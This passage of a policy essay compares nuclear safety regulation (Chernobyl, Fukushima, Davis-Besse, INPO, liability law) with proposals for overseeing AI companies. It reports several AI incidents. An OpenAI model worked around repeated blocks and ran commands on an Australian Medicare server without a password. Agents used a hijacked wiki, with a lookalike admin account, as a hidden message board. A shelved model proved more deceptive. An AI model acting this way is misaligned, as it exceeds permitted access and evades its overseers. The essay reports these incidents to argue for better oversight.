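Hendrie may have been right about the effect on the industry, but that didn't make the containment safe or unsafe. A regulator with no duty to promote reactors might still have kept the design, and the NRC found it acceptable in 1978. The reactors that melted at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011 had an early version of the design. Hydrogen leaked out of the containments and blew apart the buildings around them. The accident went far beyond what the designers had allowed for, so it does not prove that a ban would have been right, but hydrogen was one of the weaknesses Hanauer had described.

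In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and moved its regulatory staff to the new NRC. The work of developing nuclear power went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. The same officials kept regulating nuclear power, though what they were supposed to consider had changed. Hendrie became chairman of the NRC in 1977.

Jack Devanney, an engineer who campaigns for cheaper nuclear power, thinks it was a mistake to give safety its own regulator. A regulator responsible only for safety gets no credit for the electricity a plant produces and no blame for the harm done by the coal plants that run in its place, so he expects it to refuse too much. He would make one agency responsible for both supplying the power and deciding how safe it must be. In the 1970s the French regulator was part of the industry ministry, and the state electricity company effectively set its own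 standards. France built most of its reactors under this arrangement, and Devanney says no member of the public was harmed.

Devanney is right that somebody has to compare the harm from reactors with the harm from coal. But a legislature or an energy ministry can do that openly, whereas Hendrie weighed the industry's future inside a safety review, in a note that the public did not see for years. Devanney also includes Japan before 2011 among the countries that "had it right the first time", even though the Fukushima accident happened under that arrangement.

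### The flaw that Chernobyl's operators did not understand

The reactor at Chernobyl was an RBMK, a Soviet design that used graphite to slow the neutrons and water to carry away the heat. The water also absorbed some neutrons, so when it boiled into steam, the chain reaction could speed up. The control rods were also flawed, because a length of graphite hung beneath the neutron-absorbing part of each one. When a fully raised rod started to descend, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core before the absorber arrived, and power there rose for a few seconds. If nearly all the rods were raised, an emergency shutdown could therefore begin with a power surge.

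In 1983, Soviet engineers found that lowering the control rods into an RBMK reactor to shut it down could briefly increase its power. They measured the effect during start-up tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania and at Chernobyl's fourth reactor. The design institute told other organisations and proposed changes, but nobody had made them by 1986. The operating instructions required a minimum number of rods in the core without explaining that an emergency shutdown could be dangerous with fewer. An RBMK near Leningrad had also suffered fuel damage in 1975, and the authorities did not share the lessons with operators elsewhere. Those who knew of the rod problem seem to have assumed that the conditions that made it dangerous would never occur. On 26 April 1986, the crew of Chernobyl's fourth reactor ran a test at very low power with almost all the rods raised. When they pressed the shutdown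 button, the reactor exploded within seconds.

In August 1986, a Soviet delegation presented its account of the Chernobyl accident in Vienna. The IAEA's safety advisers relied on that account in their first report, and put most of the blame on operators who had broken the rules. In 1992, with more information from Soviet specialists, they revised their conclusions and gave much more weight to the reactor's design and to poor safety practices throughout the Soviet nuclear industry. Some of the supposed violations had not broken any rule. For example, no instruction had forbidden the crew to run the reactor at such low power. The advisers still criticised the crew for departing from the test plan and leaving too few control rods in the core.

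After the Chernobyl accident, Soviet engineers modified the control rods, changed the fuel and added permanent absorbers in the other RBMKs. Most of this took only a few years, so the repairs were probably practical before 1986 too. Secrecy kept operators from knowing what to avoid and kept anyone outside the Soviet nuclear ministries from insisting on a repair. It also let the institutions responsible for the flaw write the first history of the accident, and international advisers had little evidence to check it against.

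### What Japan's regulator did not ask for

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is meant to supervise. It can happen without bribery. In Japan, it grew out of habit, job rotation and a shared fear of admitting that existing plants were unsafe.

In 2002 a Japanese government panel concluded that a large tsunami could start anywhere along the ocean trench off the country's north-eastern coast, including off Fukushima. In 2008 engineers at the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran Fukushima Daiichi, used that finding to calculate that a wave could reach 15.7 metres there. The plant's defences allowed for 5.7 metres, and the reactor buildings stood about 10 metres above the sea. Managers decided that summer to ask a civil engineering society to study the method, and postponed any construction. The company gave its regulator the 15.7-metre figure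 on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the ministry responsible for promoting nuclear power. An independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament and led by Kiyoshi Kurokawa interviewed more than 1,100 people about the Fukushima accident. Its July 2012 report called the accident "man-made" and described the regulators as captives of the electricity companies. The agency and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a flood at ground level could cut off all power to the plant, but the agency neither ordered improvements nor checked whether TEPCO had made any. In the early 1990s, when another government safety body considered whether plants should prepare for a long loss of power, it asked the companies to write the justification for not doing so. After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC ordered American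 plants to prepare portable pumps and other emergency equipment. Its officials briefed the Japanese agency, which did not pass the advice to TEPCO. The commission thought the American measures might have prevented the accident.

Officials in the agency typically moved to another post in the ministry after two or three years, so they depended on the companies for technical knowledge. Both sides had also assured the public that severe accidents would not happen. A new safety requirement would have implied that the existing plants fell short, and it might have helped local residents who were suing to close them. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites two researchers, Juraku and Sugawara, who call this the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. The paper recommends that AI companies record each decision that trades safety against something else, along with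 the reasons. The advice is sensible, but TEPCO also had a written estimate of the danger, so such records would help most if somebody outside the company had the right to read them.

People still dispute how much TEPCO knew. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the state was not liable, because a sea wall based on the 2008 estimate would probably not have stopped the much larger tsunami that came. In 2025 the court upheld the acquittal of two former TEPCO executives. But a criminal court needs far more certainty than a safety engineer. An estimate too doubtful to convict anyone could still have justified watertight doors and a generator on higher ground. The agency could have ordered both if it had demanded the estimate in 2008.

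Tobey (2021) writes in *Nuclear safety and security lessons from Chernobyl and Fukushima*, his summary of a conference held ten years after the Fukushima accident, that operators and regulators had still not acted on the known risk of a fire in the pools that hold used fuel. In his view, Fukushima Daiichi avoided such a fire only by "extraordinary luck".

### The inspection that could wait

The NRC has no duty to promote nuclear power, and its engineers know the plants well. It still allowed Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant where a relief valve had stuck open in 1977, to run with a hole in the lid of its reactor vessel.

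In early 2001 workers at a similar plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in the metal tubes through which control rods enter the top of the vessel. That August the NRC asked the owners of vulnerable plants to inspect the tubes by the end of the year or explain why they could wait. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until the plant shut down for refuelling at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant but did not issue it, and the two sides agreed that the plant would shut down on 16 February.

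When the inspection finally took place, workers found a cavity about the size of a football. The cooling water contains boric acid, because boron absorbs neutrons, and acid from a leak had eaten through more than 15 centimetres of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining about a centimetre thick remained at the bottom of the cavity, and it was not designed to hold back the pressure. The NRC later estimated that the damage had raised the chance of a core melt over the preceding year by about six in 1,000, compared with its benchmark of one in 10,000 for a whole plant.

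There were warning signs at the plant. Photographs from 2000 showed rust-coloured deposits on the vessel's lid. Rust particles had been clogging air filters inside the containment so quickly that staff had to change them every day or two instead of monthly. FirstEnergy gave the NRC a misleading account of its earlier inspections, and in 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution.

The NRC's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that the agency had let the Davis-Besse plant delay an inspection largely to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown. The inspector general also found that staff had in effect demanded absolute proof of danger before closing the plant, although the law requires only that they lack reasonable assurance of its safety. The NRC's chairman rejected these findings and defended the staff's technical judgement. But only the inspection that the company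 wanted to postpone could have provided proof. Until then, nobody could rule out a serious problem, and the uncertainty favoured the company because the plant was already running. The delay did not save money, because Davis-Besse then stayed closed for two years at a cost of about $600 million.

### How well the remedies have worked

Governments have most often responded by separating regulation from promotion. The United States did so in 1975, France completed the change in 2006, and Japan set up its Nuclear Regulation Authority in 2012. In 2024 the Japanese authority refused for the first time to let a reactor restart, because there might be an active fault beneath the reactor, at Tsuruga. Independence makes it easier for regulators to refuse, but Davis-Besse shows that officials with no promotional duty may still give too much weight to a company's costs.

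Reporting rules deal with secrecy. An American plant must report emergencies to the NRC within an hour. It must also tell the NRC within eight hours if it finds that one of its main safety barriers is seriously degraded, even if nobody has been hurt, and send a detailed written report within 60 days. The NRC publishes most of these written reports, and its analysts use them to study near misses. After Chernobyl, governments agreed to a treaty that requires them to tell other countries promptly about accidents that could spread radiation across borders. Such rules have worked well for events that somebody notices, but they could not expose the hole at Davis-Besse because FirstEnergy had not looked under the deposits.

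Whistleblowers can reveal what a company would rather not report. Since 1978, American law has forbidden employers to punish nuclear workers for raising safety concerns. In the 1990s George Galatis, an engineer at the Millstone plant in Connecticut, complained that crews were moving hot fuel into the storage pool sooner and in larger amounts than the plant's licence allowed. NRC staff had known about the practice for years. After *Time* put his story on its cover in 1996, the agency kept all three Millstone reactors closed until it was satisfied with them, and one never reopened. Although the law was on his side, Galatis got more help from the press than from the regulator. Kei Sugaoka, who had inspected TEPCO reactors in Japan for General Electric, fared worse. In 2000 he told the Japanese government that records of cracks at Fukushima Daiichi were false, and officials gave his name to TEPCO.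 The public did not learn of the falsified records until 2002.

The value of in-house expertise is harder to judge, because the accidents it prevents are seldom recorded. Its absence in Japan did obvious harm. The new regulator there has since absorbed a specialist nuclear safety body and restricts staff from transferring back to the ministries that promote nuclear power. Expertise is not enough without authority, however. Hanauer understood the containment problem in 1972 but could not stop the commission from licensing the design.

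### What happened at the Medicare portal

Australia had a small test of such arrangements for AI in 2026. That June, OpenAI's researchers asked an internal model, which lacked some of the safeguards in the company's public products, to look for information about spending on medicine. The model first tried and failed to get unpublished data from a government health institute, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It then turned to a public website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the site repeatedly blocked its requests, it found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without a password. It read some non-public files and wrote a small test file to the server. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no evidence that it had seen anyone's personal information (Prime Minister of Australia's *Press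 conference* (2026)).

The breach happened on 18 June, and the government first heard of it 84 days later, on 10 September. OpenAI did not notice the breach for almost two months. Its security team had recorded it by 12 August, after a review of past training and testing that followed the Hugging Face incident. The company then waited 29 days because it wanted to finish its investigation before telling the government, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). OpenAI has since said it should have shared its early findings sooner, and in its *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it apologised for both the intrusion and its response.

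A duty to report within an hour of discovery would therefore have removed about a third of the delay. The rest came from weak monitoring, which was also the problem at Davis-Besse. Companies cannot report what they have not detected, so a reporting rule for AI needs a second rule requiring them to monitor their agents during training and testing and to review the records promptly.

The government was also slow once it had the warning. OpenAI sent its email to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, and nobody at the agency that runs the inbox read it for nearly 36 hours. Staff did not confirm the weakness until 15 September. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. The NRC has an operations centre that takes calls from plants day and night. Reports of AI incidents need a similar centre, staffed by people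 who can tell a serious incident from a routine security bug.

Most of what the public knows about the agent's behaviour comes from OpenAI, which also has the most to lose. Nothing suggests that its account is false, and Australian investigators have examined the server themselves. But the records of what the agent was trying to do belong to the company. The IAEA's advisers similarly depended on the Soviet account of the Chernobyl accident in 1986. A regulator that could obtain such records directly would not have to rely on the company's version. The Australian government has also said little. It commissioned a review of the breach and published the recommendations in November, but withheld the findings. Albanese suggested that this was for national security reasons.

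### Who promotes AI, and who polices it

Australia accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It plans to introduce a law in 2027 and create an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report incidents quickly or refusing independent tests. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the AI Safety Institute would carry out those tests from inside the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which also has the job of helping Australian industry grow. Japan's nuclear regulator was in much the same position before 2011. The arrangement might work if the institute can publish its results without the department's approval and the new regulator is outside the department.

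Other governments have also mixed the two roles. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and asked it to test models for security risks and to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The EU's AI Office enforces the AI Act while helping to promote European AI. Both bodies differ from the Atomic Energy Commission, in that the American centre cannot license anything and the AI Office has legal duties that courts can review. But both may still have to decide, as Hendrie did, whether to enforce a safety rule that would hurt the industry they are supposed to help.

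The strongest case of a dual mandate is inside AI companies, where executives responsible for revenue also decide whether a model is safe enough to use. They face the same temptation as the owner of Davis-Besse, because a model already in use brings in money every day and a doubtful test result seldom proves that it is dangerous. METR could call Anthropic's evidence on misalignment inadequate, but it could not demand better evidence. Nuclear law requires the operator to show that a plant is safe, while the law on frontier AI mostly leaves others to show that a model is dangerous, using information that only the developer has.

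Specialists are also scarce outside the companies. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people qualified to test models and investigate incidents. If they come on short secondments from AI companies or other parts of the civil service, the regulator may become as dependent as the Japanese one was. Keeping such staff will be expensive when the companies they supervise can pay them several times as much.

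Companies do have some duties to report, but the deadlines are long by nuclear standards.

| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline after discovery |
|---|---|---|
| NRC | A declared emergency | 1 hour |
| NRC | Serious degradation of a main safety barrier | 8 hours |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | A serious cybersecurity breach involving the model | 5 days |
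| New York, from January 2027 | A safety incident | 72 hours |
| California | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury |

The EU code is voluntary, though the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. California's law covers a loss of control over a model if it causes death or injury, and a model's deception of its developer if that deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The breach of the Medicare portal hurt nobody, and the agent does not appear to have deceived OpenAI, so the company probably would not have had to report it under that law. The NRC's eight-hour rule, by contrast, applies to a damaged safeguard whether or not harm follows. Bills pending in Congress would require AI companies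 to report near misses too.

Australia may go further than California. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), a review recommended that ministers consider requiring misaligned behaviour to be reported within a set time. It also recommended exploring legal protection for developers and others who disclose incidents and near misses, and considering a new crime of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from causing harm. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, argues that the threat of prosecution is necessary because AI companies are too rich for fines to deter them.

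These proposals may work against each other. A company that fears prosecution has a reason not to look closely at its logs, and its staff have a reason not to write down what they find. Parliament could reduce the conflict by protecting prompt, honest reports and keeping the heaviest penalties for concealment. Prosecutors took a similar approach to FirstEnergy, which paid $28 million after they pursued it for misleading the NRC, not for having a corroded reactor. Australia would also need to protect employees who contact the regulator directly and keep their names from their employers.

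### Would a joint committee on AI work?

In December 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, proposed a committee on AI safety with members from both parties and both chambers of Congress, modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress established in 1946. She announced it together with a call to pause development of the most advanced models, construction of new data centres and sales of powerful chips to China (Popli, 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*). In a post, she said she wanted the committee to have "full power to pass laws and conduct oversight of the industry" (Slotkin, 2026). The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, has also proposed a joint committee to deal with the danger of AI that automates AI research, in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026).

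The original Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was unusually powerful. Its nine senators and nine representatives could send the same bill to both chambers, which joint committees normally cannot do. The law required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". Committee members served for years and employed expert staff, so they could question the commission in detail. Congress now divides responsibility for AI among many committees that lack this depth of knowledge, a weakness Slotkin's proposal would address.

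Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy sometimes used its power to improve safety. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission's own advisers warned that they did not have enough information to be sure that Fermi 1, a reactor planned near Detroit, would be safe. The commission kept their report confidential and approved construction anyway. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the joint committee, objected publicly. The next year Congress made the advisers a permanent body by law, required them to publish their reports on reactor applications, and required public hearings. These reforms lasted, and they came from legislators who knew enough to see what the commission was doing.

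But the committee was also one of nuclear power's strongest supporters. Several of its leading members represented states with large nuclear facilities, and they often criticised the commission for building reactors too slowly. In 1965 the commission wrote to the committee that the worst accident might do substantially more damage than its 1957 study had estimated. Congress still renewed the industry's protection against large damage claims that year. Because one committee controlled nearly all nuclear legislation, critics had few other places in Congress to take their objections. The committee kept its dual mandate for nearly three years after the commission's ended. The House took away its power over legislation in January 1977, and Congress abolished it later that year.

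Slotkin, by contrast, wants to slow AI down rather than build it faster. That may not last, because members change, and legislators with data centres or AI companies in their states will have good reasons to ask for seats. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican congressman, already accuses technology executives of writing their own rules and funding the politicians who vote on them. An industry that wanted to capture AI policy would find one powerful committee easier to influence than a dozen weaker ones. The new House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has no power to write laws, has a dual mandate of safety and innovation in its name.

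The atomic committee also relied on a government agency that owned the fuel, ran the laboratories and had to answer its questions. No such agency exists for AI, and the companies hold most of the information. A new committee would therefore learn little unless Congress made the companies disclose it or created a regulator that could collect it. Congress could give the new committee the old one's right to be kept informed, and apply it to the companies as well as to the government, but it would be wiser not to copy the old committee's monopoly on oversight. If other committees could also hold hearings on the companies and obtain the same records, a member who thought the joint committee was ignoring a danger could raise it with one of them.

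## Can companies police one another, and who pays for a disaster?

Engineers at rival companies would know better than members of Congress what to ask an AI company. American reactor operators have used such expertise since 1979 by inspecting and grading one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The Price-Anderson Act also requires them to help pay for one another's accidents. Both arrangements give each company a reason to want the others to be careful, and people have proposed versions of both for AI.

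### How reactor operators grade one another

The commission that investigated Three Mile Island told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards. Two months later the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private non-profit organisation. Chief executives of the member companies fill most of the seats on its board. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2025) states that every company with a licence to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to it continuously. INPO spends about $110 million a year, or a little over $1 million per reactor, and most of the money comes from members' dues.

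After the Gulf of Mexico oil spill of 2010, a presidential commission studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry. *Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, 2011) describes how an INPO inspection worked at the time. A team had about 20 people. A third were permanent INPO inspectors, a third were on loan from operators for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. They studied the plant's records for two weeks, then spent two weeks on site watching people work and putting control-room crews through simulated emergencies. Writing and reviewing the report took another week or two. The inspectors compared the plant with the industry's best practice, which is often stricter than the NRC's rules, and the plant had to reply with a plan for fixing each weakness.

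INPO gave each site a grade from 1, the best, to 5. At a conference each November, INPO's president took the chief executives into a private room and read out every grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. A 5 meant that the plant would shut down, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. About 40 per cent of sites got a 1, and at the conference dinner INPO congratulated those plants and named no others.

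Outsiders do not see the grades. INPO says plant workers speak frankly because they trust it to keep what they say private. But if INPO learns that a plant has broken federal rules and the operator has not told the NRC, it makes sure the agency finds out.

INPO also deals with two of the failures that led to Three Mile Island, bad training and lost warnings. Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, explains that a five-person panel, three of them from outside the electricity companies, decides every six years whether to renew the accreditation of a plant's training programmes. The panel can put a programme on probation or withdraw its accreditation. According to the NRC, INPO's members must report the most urgent events in a shared database within six working days. INPO analyses the reports and sends recommendations to every plant, and its inspectors later check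 whether the plants have acted on them.

INPO membership is voluntary, but leaving would be expensive. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the operators jointly own, insures their plants against damage. It reads INPO's reports and charges less for plants with better grades. No operator has tried to leave INPO. One that did would have to show the insurer that it had found equally good oversight elsewhere, and would probably lose its cover.

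### Why the operators agreed

Before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, each company kept largely to itself. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard history of INPO, argues that the accident showed operators how much they depended on the worst of them. The NRC stopped issuing new operating licences for almost a year afterwards and ordered changes at plants across the country, including well-run ones. A second meltdown might have closed the whole industry. A careful operator could not protect itself just by running its own plants well, so it also had to make sure careless operators improved. Economists call safety of this kind a weakest-link good, because its level depends on whoever contributes least.

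The operators wanted INPO because they feared another accident, but INPO also needed a way to deal with a member that ignored it. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems at Peach Bottom, the plant that the NRC closed in 1987 because staff were sleeping on shift. The owner, Philadelphia Electric, did too little, and INPO responded with more inspections, meetings and letters. After the closure, a panel of industry executives that INPO had assembled condemned the company's restart plan, and several of the company's leaders lost their jobs. Other operators learned to take INPO seriously, but its private pressure had failed for more than two years before the NRC used its legal power to close the plant.

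### Did it make reactors safer?

American reactors improved a great deal after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. They produced about 56 per cent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90 per cent in the early 2000s. Emergency shutdowns fell to a record low in 2021, although they rose again in late 2023 and early 2024. No American power reactor has suffered core damage since the 1979 accident.

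INPO's contribution is hard to separate from the effects of stricter NRC rules, better training and growing experience, because every operator joined, leaving no plants outside INPO for comparison. Ownership also changed. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that deregulating electricity markets and concentrating reactors in fewer companies were associated with a 10 per cent improvement in operating performance, mostly because reactors shut down less often and for shorter periods.

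*The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations* (Khan, 1998), a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used a computer simulation to try to isolate INPO's effect. Khan linked a model of how information moved between INPO and the operators to an existing model of a nuclear company. In the simulation, INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. This shows how INPO could have helped, but the size of the simulated benefit depends on assumptions about how much operators learn from one another. The events at Peach Bottom are more convincing because INPO's letters, the closure and the dismissals can be traced in sequence.

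Davis-Besse is evidence against relying on peer inspection. INPO was inspecting the plant regularly while acid ate through the lid of its reactor vessel, and both INPO and the NRC missed the hole. In 2003, after the hole was discovered, INPO began special visits to look for this kind of corrosion. A plant can also have good operating figures and still be exposed to a rare danger. Japanese reactors had some of the fewest unplanned shutdowns in the world in the 1980s and 1990s, but the sea wall at Fukushima Daiichi was far too low.

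### The start-ups that have not joined

INPO now has less influence over newcomers to the industry. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), an E&E News article, covers nine companies in a government pilot programme for new types of reactor. Only one, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Oklo hoped to join during 2026. An adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit to INPO's methods because the NRC had not yet decided how to oversee very small commercial reactors. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, thought newcomers tend to regard INPO as more red tape because they have not yet seen it save them money. They also have designs to keep secret, and INPO is negotiating confidentiality agreements with some of them.

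Many of the companies that have not joined have only designs on paper, and 11 reactor suppliers, including some other newcomers, are members, so this is not yet a broad refusal to join. But an accident at a start-up's reactor would also damage public trust in the established operators, who cannot make the start-up join.

The NRC is meanwhile relying more on INPO. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, has defended plans to reduce inspections by citing the industry's own safety culture, and told Camacho that INPO's methods were "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". The NRC put 90 of 95 reactors in its top category for 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. INPO has also changed its monitoring since 2020 to reduce the burden on its best plants. Both organisations are supervising plants less closely because the plants have done well under close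 supervision, but neither can be sure that they will do as well without it.

### Who pays after a nuclear accident

In the 1950s, electricity companies and manufacturers did not want to build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to limit what they could lose. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that the reactor's owner takes on all liability for harm to the public, even if another company made the part that failed. After a severe release of radiation, the owner must also give up most of its legal defences, which spares victims a long argument about whose fault it was.

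Private insurers pay the first $500 million. If that is not enough, the owners of all 95 large reactors in the scheme pay equal shares for each reactor, wherever the accident happened. They owe at most $158 million per reactor plus a surcharge of up to five per cent, or about $166 million in total, and need not pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any one year. Together the two layers provide about $16.3 billion for each accident. If the damage is greater, Congress decides whether to provide more, and the Act does not specify where the money would come from.

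The table applies today's rules to four accidents. The Three Mile Island figure is what insurers paid, and the Fukushima figure is an estimate of compensation, explained below.

| Damage to the public | Private insurers pay | All reactor owners pay | Cost per reactor | Left for Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $71 million (Three Mile Island) | $71 million | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| $10 billion | $0.5 billion | $9.5 billion | $100 million | Nothing |
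| $30 billion | $0.5 billion | $15.8 billion | $166 million | $13.7 billion |
| $91 billion (Fukushima, three reactors) | $0.5 billion | $47.3 billion | $498 million | $43 billion |

In the $10 billion accident, a company with 20 reactors would owe $2 billion even if its own plants had run perfectly. The yearly limit would spread the payments over more than four years, so victims would have to wait.

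The scheme worked well for Three Mile Island, where the claim was much smaller. NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes how insurance adjusters gave families who had left the area money for living expenses. The adjusters asked them to return whatever they did not spend, and the families returned several thousand dollars. The last lawsuit ended in 2003.

Fukushima cost far more. TEPCO expects to pay ¥13.67 trillion in compensation, or about $91 billion at 150 yen to the dollar (Japan IR, 2026). American law would treat releases from three reactors as three accidents, so the liability limit would be $47.8 billion, roughly half that amount. Guava News' *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Estimated to Cost ¥23.4 Trillion* (2026) puts the total bill, including the clean-up of the plant, at about $156 billion. Dismantling the plant accounts for ¥8 trillion of that, or about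 $53 billion (The Nation Thailand's *TEPCO books 903-B.-yen special loss over N-plant decommissioning*). The NRC requires American operators to carry only $1.06 billion of insurance for cleaning up their own sites.

### Is the limit a subsidy?

Critics say that the Price-Anderson Act subsidises nuclear power, because victims or taxpayers bear any damage above the limit. Supporters say that it gives victims a large fund without years of litigation, at little cost to the taxpayer. Both can be right. The yearly value of the limit to the owner of one reactor is roughly:

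S ≈ p × (D − L)

Here p is the chance that a reactor has a very large accident in a given year, D is the damage it would do and L is the limit. If D is $91 billion and L is $16.3 billion, the damage above the limit is about $75 billion. The world has had two accidents with very large releases, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate p is one in 10,000 and the subsidy is $7.5 million a year, perhaps two per cent of what a large reactor earns from electricity sales. If American plants are a hundred times safer than that, the subsidy is only $75,000 a year. Disagreements about the subsidy are therefore mostly about p, which nobody can measure well.

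The limit on liability might also make operators less careful, but removing it would not necessarily fix that. Suppose a company worth $30 billion has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $300 billion of damage. The expected harm is $30 million a year, but the company can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is $3 million. Even with no legal limit on its liability, it would refuse to spend $10 million a year on a safeguard that eliminated the risk. Japan set no limit on TEPCO's liability, yet the company still postponed protecting Fukushima Daiichi against a large tsunami. After the accident, the Japanese state had to rescue TEPCO so that it could keep paying victims.

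American operators have other reasons to be careful. A meltdown destroys an expensive plant, and the shared charge gives each owner a stake in everyone else's safety. Rees thinks the operators created INPO because they feared losing the whole industry. Jack Devanney, the engineer who wants cheaper nuclear power, thinks they did so because of the shared charge, which he calls a "suicide pact". The figures fit Rees's explanation better and make Devanney's doubtful. In 1979 an operator could owe no more than $5 million per reactor for another company's accident, and the claims from Three Mile Island never exceeded the private insurance.

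Devanney's stronger point is that INPO has no competitors, and the big electricity companies that run it have little reason to welcome newcomers. He would repeal the Price-Anderson Act, pay victims fixed sums according to their radiation dose, and have inspectors answer to insurers. Plants could choose among rival inspection firms, as shipowners do. But a firm that depends on the customer it inspects may be too lenient. The oil tanker *Erika* had a valid certificate from such a firm when it broke up off Brittany in 1999, and French courts later held the firm partly responsible.

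The shared charge also leaves out reactors that generate less than 100 megawatts. Several of the start-ups that have not joined INPO plan to build smaller ones than that, so they would not have to pay for anyone else's accident either. The reactors' owners would need at most $74 million of insurance, and the federal government would cover further damage up to a total of $560 million.

### What one AI company did alone

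In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was permitted to do. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

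OpenAI's delay is good evidence that an AI company will sometimes give up revenue for safety when no regulator requires it. But the delay lasted only weeks, and it came soon after the Hugging Face break-in, when OpenAI had good reason to appear careful. OpenAI also wrote the standard, ran the tests and decided that the successor was good enough. If a rival had built the same model, outsiders could not have known whether that company would release it.

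OpenAI was less forthcoming about another problem. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while working on tasks together. They created an account that looked like the administrator's by replacing one letter of the name with a nearly identical Cyrillic one. OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before it told the public. Other companies running similar agents could have used the warning. INPO's rules would have required a nuclear plant to share such a warning by a deadline.

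### Would an INPO for AI work?

In October 2026 Bhardwaj argued that AI companies should regulate themselves before they lose credibility and face legal consequences, and that the nuclear industry has shown how. He still thinks government regulation is essential. His description of AI companies as hostages of one another echoes Rees, but it covers two different pressures. Fear of shared lawsuits and strict laws gives each company a reason to police the others, as reactor operators did. The pressure to match a rival's reckless launch pushes companies to take risks themselves, and reactor operators with regional monopolies hardly felt that pressure.

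AI companies already share safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and Amazon and Meta joined later. It publishes guidance on testing models and managing risks, and has helped fund outside safety research. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities, which resembles INPO's exchange of event reports. But the forum does not send teams of engineers from rival companies into its members' laboratories or grade what they find. Those were the INPO practices that embarrassed chief executives into acting.

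Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays a report of a more ambitious plan, in which the three companies would set up their own standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers, examines them and can fine or expel them. The model is promising, but FINRA's power comes from the law. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals. An AI standards body that companies could leave whenever they liked would lack that power.

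American finance has also tried voluntary oversight. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission started a voluntary programme that let the largest investment banks assess much of their own risk. Its chairman ended the programme in 2008, after Bear Stearns collapsed, and called it "fundamentally flawed". The oil spill commission cited this as a reason never to let industry inspections replace a regulator. At Peach Bottom, INPO had the backing of a regulator, the NRC. An American industry body for AI would have no such backing unless Congress created a regulator with the power to stop a company from training or using a dangerous model.

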